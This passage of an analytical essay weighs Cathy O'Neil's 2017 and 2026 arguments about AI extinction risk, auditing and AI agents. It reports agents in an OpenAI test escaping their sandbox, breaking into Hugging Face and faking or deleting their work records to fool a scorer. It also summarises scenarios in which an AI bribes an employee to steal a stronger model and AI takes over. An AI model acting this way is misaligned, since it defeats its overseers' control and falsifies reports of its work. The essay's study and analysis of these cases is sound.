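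A simpler explanation for the timing is that Coxon had resigned the week before, and his post had drawn over 110 million views within about a day, according to Axios. It's also hard to see how a call to slow AI down would weaken the opposition to data centers. By Lennard's own account, that opposition became a mass movement in the years after 2023, when the heads of the major AI companies signed a public statement about extinction. Fear of extinction evidently didn't prevent the movement from growing, although nobody can say how large it would have been otherwise.

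Geoff Mulgan, who once ran policy in Tony Blair's Downing Street, argues in *The AI distraction machine* (2026) that technology companies pay for ethics centers and for research on the safety of their models, nearly always as an alternative to legislation. He says this work draws in bright people who might otherwise be writing enforceable rules. His main example is the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where the British government launched an AI Safety Institute. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), the AI researcher Timnit Gebru says that company leaders advertise their faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that they can avoid liability under existing laws.

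Mulgan's mechanism is plausible, and it is stronger than anything in O'Neil's essay because someone could check whether Britain would have passed a law on automated decisions without the summit, or whether foundations that took up extinction risk cut their grants for work on discrimination. But not all legislators follow the companies' lead. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, while accepting that catastrophe couldn't be ruled out.

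### Would the average person notice?

O'Neil's claim about the average person horrified Alexander more than anything else in the essay. He replied in Slate Star Codex that if a singularity goes badly, the average person will be "very, very dead", along with everyone else, rich and poor. If it goes well, they will see the end of poverty and disease. He was asking whether either outcome would make a difference to ordinary people if it happened, not asking readers to believe that it would happen. He pointed out that earlier advances, such as the Green Revolution in farming, had saved hundreds of millions of lives in poor countries.

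O'Neil's claim is false if taken literally. She says it applies to the singularity as the worried believers imagine it, and they often imagine that everybody dies.

A kinder reading is that she is talking about power. Her examples in that passage include insurers who charge people more for having low credit scores and police who use algorithms to decide which neighborhoods to patrol. The people affected didn't agree to the system, can't see how it works and have nobody to appeal to. She makes much the same complaints about the LSI-R. A superintelligence that ruled people, or a company that used one to rule them, would treat them the same way on a larger scale.

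On this reading, the claim holds for futures in which people survive. The reading also puts O'Neil's view closer to Bostrom's than she seems to realize. He counts some catastrophes that humanity survives as existential, comparing them to a life sentence for the species, and his list of possible dangers includes technologies that make permanent global totalitarianism more likely. If the "e-capitalism" that O'Neil fears most became permanent and bad enough, it could meet his definition.

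It doesn't make the claim true of extinction. A prisoner with an unfair risk score may still get out, and a legislature can abolish the score, but death can't be reversed. Even if people survived, permanent rule by a machine would be much worse for them than a bad scheduling program is for a barista, who can find another job.

If the real objection is to unaccountable power, it applies to the AI companies too. Coxon complained that a few firms were risking everyone's lives, and the people at risk never agreed to that either. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, put O'Neil among the "reformers" who oppose the "doomsayers", and they warn against letting apocalyptic fears distract from immediate concerns. But they also describe the whole dispute as a contest over power and who should be accountable, and they think society can deal with more than one problem at a time. An outside inspector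 with the authority to block a model's release could check the model for both discrimination and dangerous abilities. The two checks need different experts, though, and somebody would still have to decide how much to spend on each.

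## What she has said since ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and warnings of extinction soon spread from internet forums to newspapers and legislatures. O'Neil seems to have said little about them for the next three years. Her main policy statement from that time is *Dealing with High Impact AI*, which she wrote for a US Senate forum on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened in Britain. She doesn't mention extinction in it. Her reasons to worry about AI include a lawsuit accusing the insurer State Farm of discriminating against Black policyholders and a chatbot for people with eating disorders that gave out weight-loss advice.

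The statement also explains how she audits an algorithm. She starts by asking "For whom could this fail?" and specifying who uses the system, where, and for which decisions. Then she asks the people affected how it could hurt them and measures whether it does. She sets limits for these measurements, like those on the gauges in an aircraft cockpit. For student loans, one limit might be that average interest rates for different races stay within a percentage point of each other, after accounting for credit scores. O'Neil wrote that no checklist could cover the safety of all AI systems, but that an auditor could reliably assess a particular system.

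### A podcast for skeptics

In January 2026 O'Neil and her colleague Jake Appel launched the podcast *AI Skeptics*, which she announced in *New podcast!! AI Skeptics* (2026). It belongs to OCEAN, a nonprofit she started. She had considered writing a sequel to *Weapons of Math Destruction*, but a book takes her about four years and she expected it to be out of date by then. Episodes through May covered schools, artists, billionaires and a possible crash in AI investment. None had extinction in its title, though the notes to one linked to a New York Times article about chatbots and biological weapons.

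O'Neil gave her SuperDataScience interview in mid-July, and it was released on the 28th, according to *AI Skeptics (Casino Journalism) and SuperDataScience* (2026). The host, Jon Krohn, asked whether AI would soon do all digital work as well as human experts. She called this "so beyond what I think is reasonable or plausible". Her test was whether anyone would choose a restaurant because of a glowing review written by AI. She was sure nobody would, because the AI wouldn't know what it was talking about.

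A restaurant review suits her case unusually well as an example, because it is useful only if the reviewer ate the food. A computer program is useful if it runs, whoever wrote it. By September O'Neil herself was writing that AI was "good at math" and "really really good at hacking into systems", which are both digital work.

She expects AI to degrade most workers rather than replace them. She takes this idea from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which describes how managers studied skilled metalworkers, wrote down what the workers knew, and hired lower-paid people to feed sheets of metal into machines. O'Neil thinks the same is now happening to office workers. Her list of the most terrifying algorithms now includes chatbots that tell children to kill themselves, and OCEAN has been working with a lawyer for bereaved parents.

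### The argument of September 2026

Extinction became a major news story in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger gave his estimate. O'Neil responded with a special podcast episode on "AI and the End of the World (or the End of the Internet)" and, on 16 September, with the essay *AI Threatens the Internet, Not Humanity*. Much of it is about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

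1. Extinction scenarios all begin with people getting comfortable handing their finances, the power grid or weapons to AI agents, which seem obedient and reliable.
2. Real agents are plainly not reliable. They scheme, hack, commit crimes and make stupid mistakes.
3. So people won't trust agents enough to hand these things over.
4. Agents also have no bodies, so they couldn't attack anyone even if they wanted to.

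This is much better than the arguments against extinction risk in her 2017 essay, because it is about what AI and people will do, and a reader can check each step.

### Do the scenarios all begin with trust?

As an example of the scenarios she means, O'Neil links to *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who has won the Fields Medal. Tsimerman had been a guest on *AI Skeptics* a few weeks earlier to discuss leaving his professorship for OpenAI's safety team. Critch and Tsimerman tell five stories in which AI helps to kill all or nearly all humans, and sort them by who, if anyone, intends to kill.

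| Who intends to kill | What people hand over | How people die |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Jobs, political office and most of the economy | Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines replace farms, and people starve |
| States | Command of huge drone fleets, with automatic rules for striking back | Border clashes escalate into a world war |
| Companies | Little, outside the robotics companies themselves | Robotics companies and governments fight, and one company releases a pathogen after an attack on another |
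| Individuals | Nothing the plot depends on | Terrorists practice with AI in a simulated world, then attack the real one |
| AI | Many business decisions, though people restrict the most capable systems | Two AI systems seize the internet and many robots, win a war and later exterminate the survivors |

O'Neil's summary doesn't fully fit any of these. In two of the stories people hand over a great deal, but no machine then decides to kill everyone. The terrorists and the robotics company don't need the public's trust.

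The story in which AI intends to kill comes closest, but it also includes the distrust that O'Neil thinks will save people. In it, a strong taboo stops the most capable systems from doing anything that affects a person without consent. The trouble starts with a social media system that people thought was too limited to be dangerous. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AI company, and bribes and frightens the employee into stealing a more capable system for it.

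Critch and Tsimerman offer the stories as possibilities, with one example of each kind, so a flaw in one plot doesn't rule out other ways of reaching the same end. O'Neil could have attacked the stories as far-fetched. In one, customers in 2026 get upset when they reach a human and ask for a machine instead, while O'Neil told Krohn that all her tricks for reaching a human had stopped working.

### What distrust can prevent

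O'Neil's evidence that agents are untrustworthy includes a break-in that July, when agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later said that its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day earlier if it had been running, as Henry (2026) explains in *Unread, Not Unreadable*.

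The break-in strongly supports her claim that people shouldn't trust agents, but it weakens her conclusion. Refusing to give an agent control of something is no protection if the agent can take control without permission. The agents broke into Hugging Face, and O'Neil expects criminals' agents to break into banks.

Her argument also depends on untrustworthy agents looking untrustworthy. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the break-in, found that the agents had researched how to fake or delete the records of their work because they thought a scorer would read them. According to Henry, about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated included some successful faking, all of it minor. If agents make fewer mistakes in a few years, people may trust them more, whether or not they should.

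O'Neil writes that "we" won't hand over control, but it isn't clear who she means. On 18 September, two days after the essay, she complained on mathbabe that Mastercard had joined Visa in letting AI agents shop for customers, and worried that this was "exactly the wrong direction". A shopping agent has far less control than an agent running a bank would, but companies were giving agents some control over money at a time when most Americans distrusted the people who built them.

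O'Neil's work describes many systems that institutions adopted without the trust of the people affected, such as the LSI-R, which prisoners didn't choose. In the SuperDataScience interview, she talked about schools that judged teachers with what was "a random number generator pretty much" and never compared it with the old method. She also said AI had replaced people in customer service because companies could get away with it, not because it worked well. If companies and schools behave like this, public distrust may not stop a power company from doing the same.

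She also cites the protests against data centers, which she thinks are partly about jobs. But people who expect AI to take their jobs may distrust their employers rather than doubt that AI can do the work.

The most plausible part of O'Neil's argument is that if AI agents keep causing embarrassing trouble while they control little, governments may take it as a warning and become too frightened to give them weapons. But she doesn't show that governments are being this careful. She writes only that she is "very much hoping" weapons systems are off the internet.

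### No fists

O'Neil says AI agents "don't have fists" and can't come out of the internet to punch anyone. In the stories she links to, machines use robots and drones or get people to act for them.

She also says that voting in the United States is secure partly because voting machines are not connected to the internet. The first commenter under her essay, David Jao, replied that this reminded him of Stuxnet, a computer virus that the US and Israel designed to attack Iranian uranium enrichment plants, which were also offline. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, which shows that software with no body can wreck heavy machinery even when that machinery is kept offline. But breaking centrifuges with the resources of two governments is far easier than killing everyone.

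O'Neil's other reassurance is that the authorities can find and prosecute whoever programmed an agent that steals. In her 18 September post, she admitted that international crime rings would be hard to prosecute and that an American "kill switch" for AI wouldn't stop them. Such a switch also wouldn't stop a foreign group that wanted to do something worse than steal.

### Will banks leave the internet?

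O'Neil expects organized criminals to use armies of AI agents, with faked voices and profiles of their victims, to empty bank accounts on a large scale. This leads to her "not-crazy prediction" that within two years, perhaps sooner, banks will cut themselves off from the internet and customers will walk to a branch for cash because no digital wallet will be safe. She guesses that the power grid will have to disconnect too, but gives no date.

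O'Neil's prediction about the banks has a deadline of 16 September 2028. She gives no probability and doesn't say what counts as disconnecting, but her picture of people walking to the bank suggests a test. She was right if most large American banks have by then stopped letting customers see their accounts and move money online, mainly because of criminal AI, and wrong if customers can still log in as usual, even if thefts have soared. A bank that shuts its website for a week after an attack, or that blocks AI agents but still serves people online, shouldn't count as disconnected.

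In early October she linked to a Wall Street Journal report under the heading "Oh look, banks are being hacked by AI" and added, "This is just the beginning." The hacks support her prediction about crime, but not the one about how banks will respond. Banks have put up with online fraud for decades. They can delay large transfers, ask for more proof of identity or refund the victims, all of which are probably cheaper than reopening enough branches to serve everyone in person. Her forecast about the banks will most likely fail, though she deserves credit for giving a date.

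### Can anyone audit a frontier model?

In her Senate statement, O'Neil describes starting an audit by specifying a use case. That is hard to do for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.

The auditor of a hiring test knows who the applicants are and how a wrong score would harm them. A frontier model might help write a legal brief, a love letter and a computer virus, so its auditor has no single use case to examine or group of people to ask. Agents are even harder to audit because they choose their own steps. An auditor checking OpenAI's cybersecurity test in June would probably not have thought to ask Hugging Face how the test could go wrong for that company. In May, on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026), O'Neil and the law scholar Kevin Frazier discussed the danger that audits create a false sense of security.

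*Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, proposes a different kind of audit, in which outsiders with deep access to confidential information verify what AI developers claim about safety and security. The auditors would examine the whole organization, including how a company uses its models internally and how it makes decisions about safety.

An auditor could hardly show that a model is safe in everything it might do. Checking whether a company does what it claims and meets relevant standards is easier, and it doesn't depend on a single use case. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so an audit of OpenAI's products could have missed it. But an auditor with access to the company could have asked whether anyone had switched on the monitoring, which can be answered without predicting what an agent will do.

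Even so, the work is hard. METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and, as Henry notes, could not question the main model involved. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of words or word fragments long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to help read them, and then had to worry about whether that AI was reliable.

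There are also too few auditors. A Massachusetts proposal would give independent organizations early access to models and the power to question companies, but Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff them. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI in *Expert Comment*. These problems are good reasons to expect bad audits for some time, but they don't show that good audits are impossible.

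### 2017 and 2026 compared

| Subject | 2017 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm happening now | Hiring tests, sentencing scores, Facebook's effect on democracy | Algorithms from her book, still in use, and chatbots that tell children to kill themselves | Kept and extended |
| People who talk about AI's future | Rich optimists, and worriers who read dystopian science fiction when young | Tech leaders whom wealth has spoiled and who read the same fiction; safety staff who won't admit the real danger | Mostly kept |
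| Why extinction is unlikely | A "small (but positive!)" probability, with no reasons | People won't hand over control, and agents have no bodies | New |
| What AI is good at | Games with clear rules for winning | Mathematics and hacking, but not all digital work | New |
| The average person | Wouldn't care whether a superintelligence or scheduling software was in charge | Will have to give up online banking | Old claim absent from the September essay |
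| Imagining future suffering | No need, because people already suffer | A dated forecast of disaster for the internet | Dropped in practice |
| What to do | Fix unfair models and audit them | Audit algorithmic systems, sue companies, prosecute people responsible for large-scale harm, keep agents out of finance | Kept and extended |

O'Neil has also become more inclined to blame institutions than individuals. In 2017 she dwelt more on the personal failings of rich futurists. She told Krohn on SuperDataScience that when someone asked her which three people she would shoot if she could get away with it, she said nobody, because they are all "products of the system". She thinks anyone would become a jerk after a week of hearing how clever they were.
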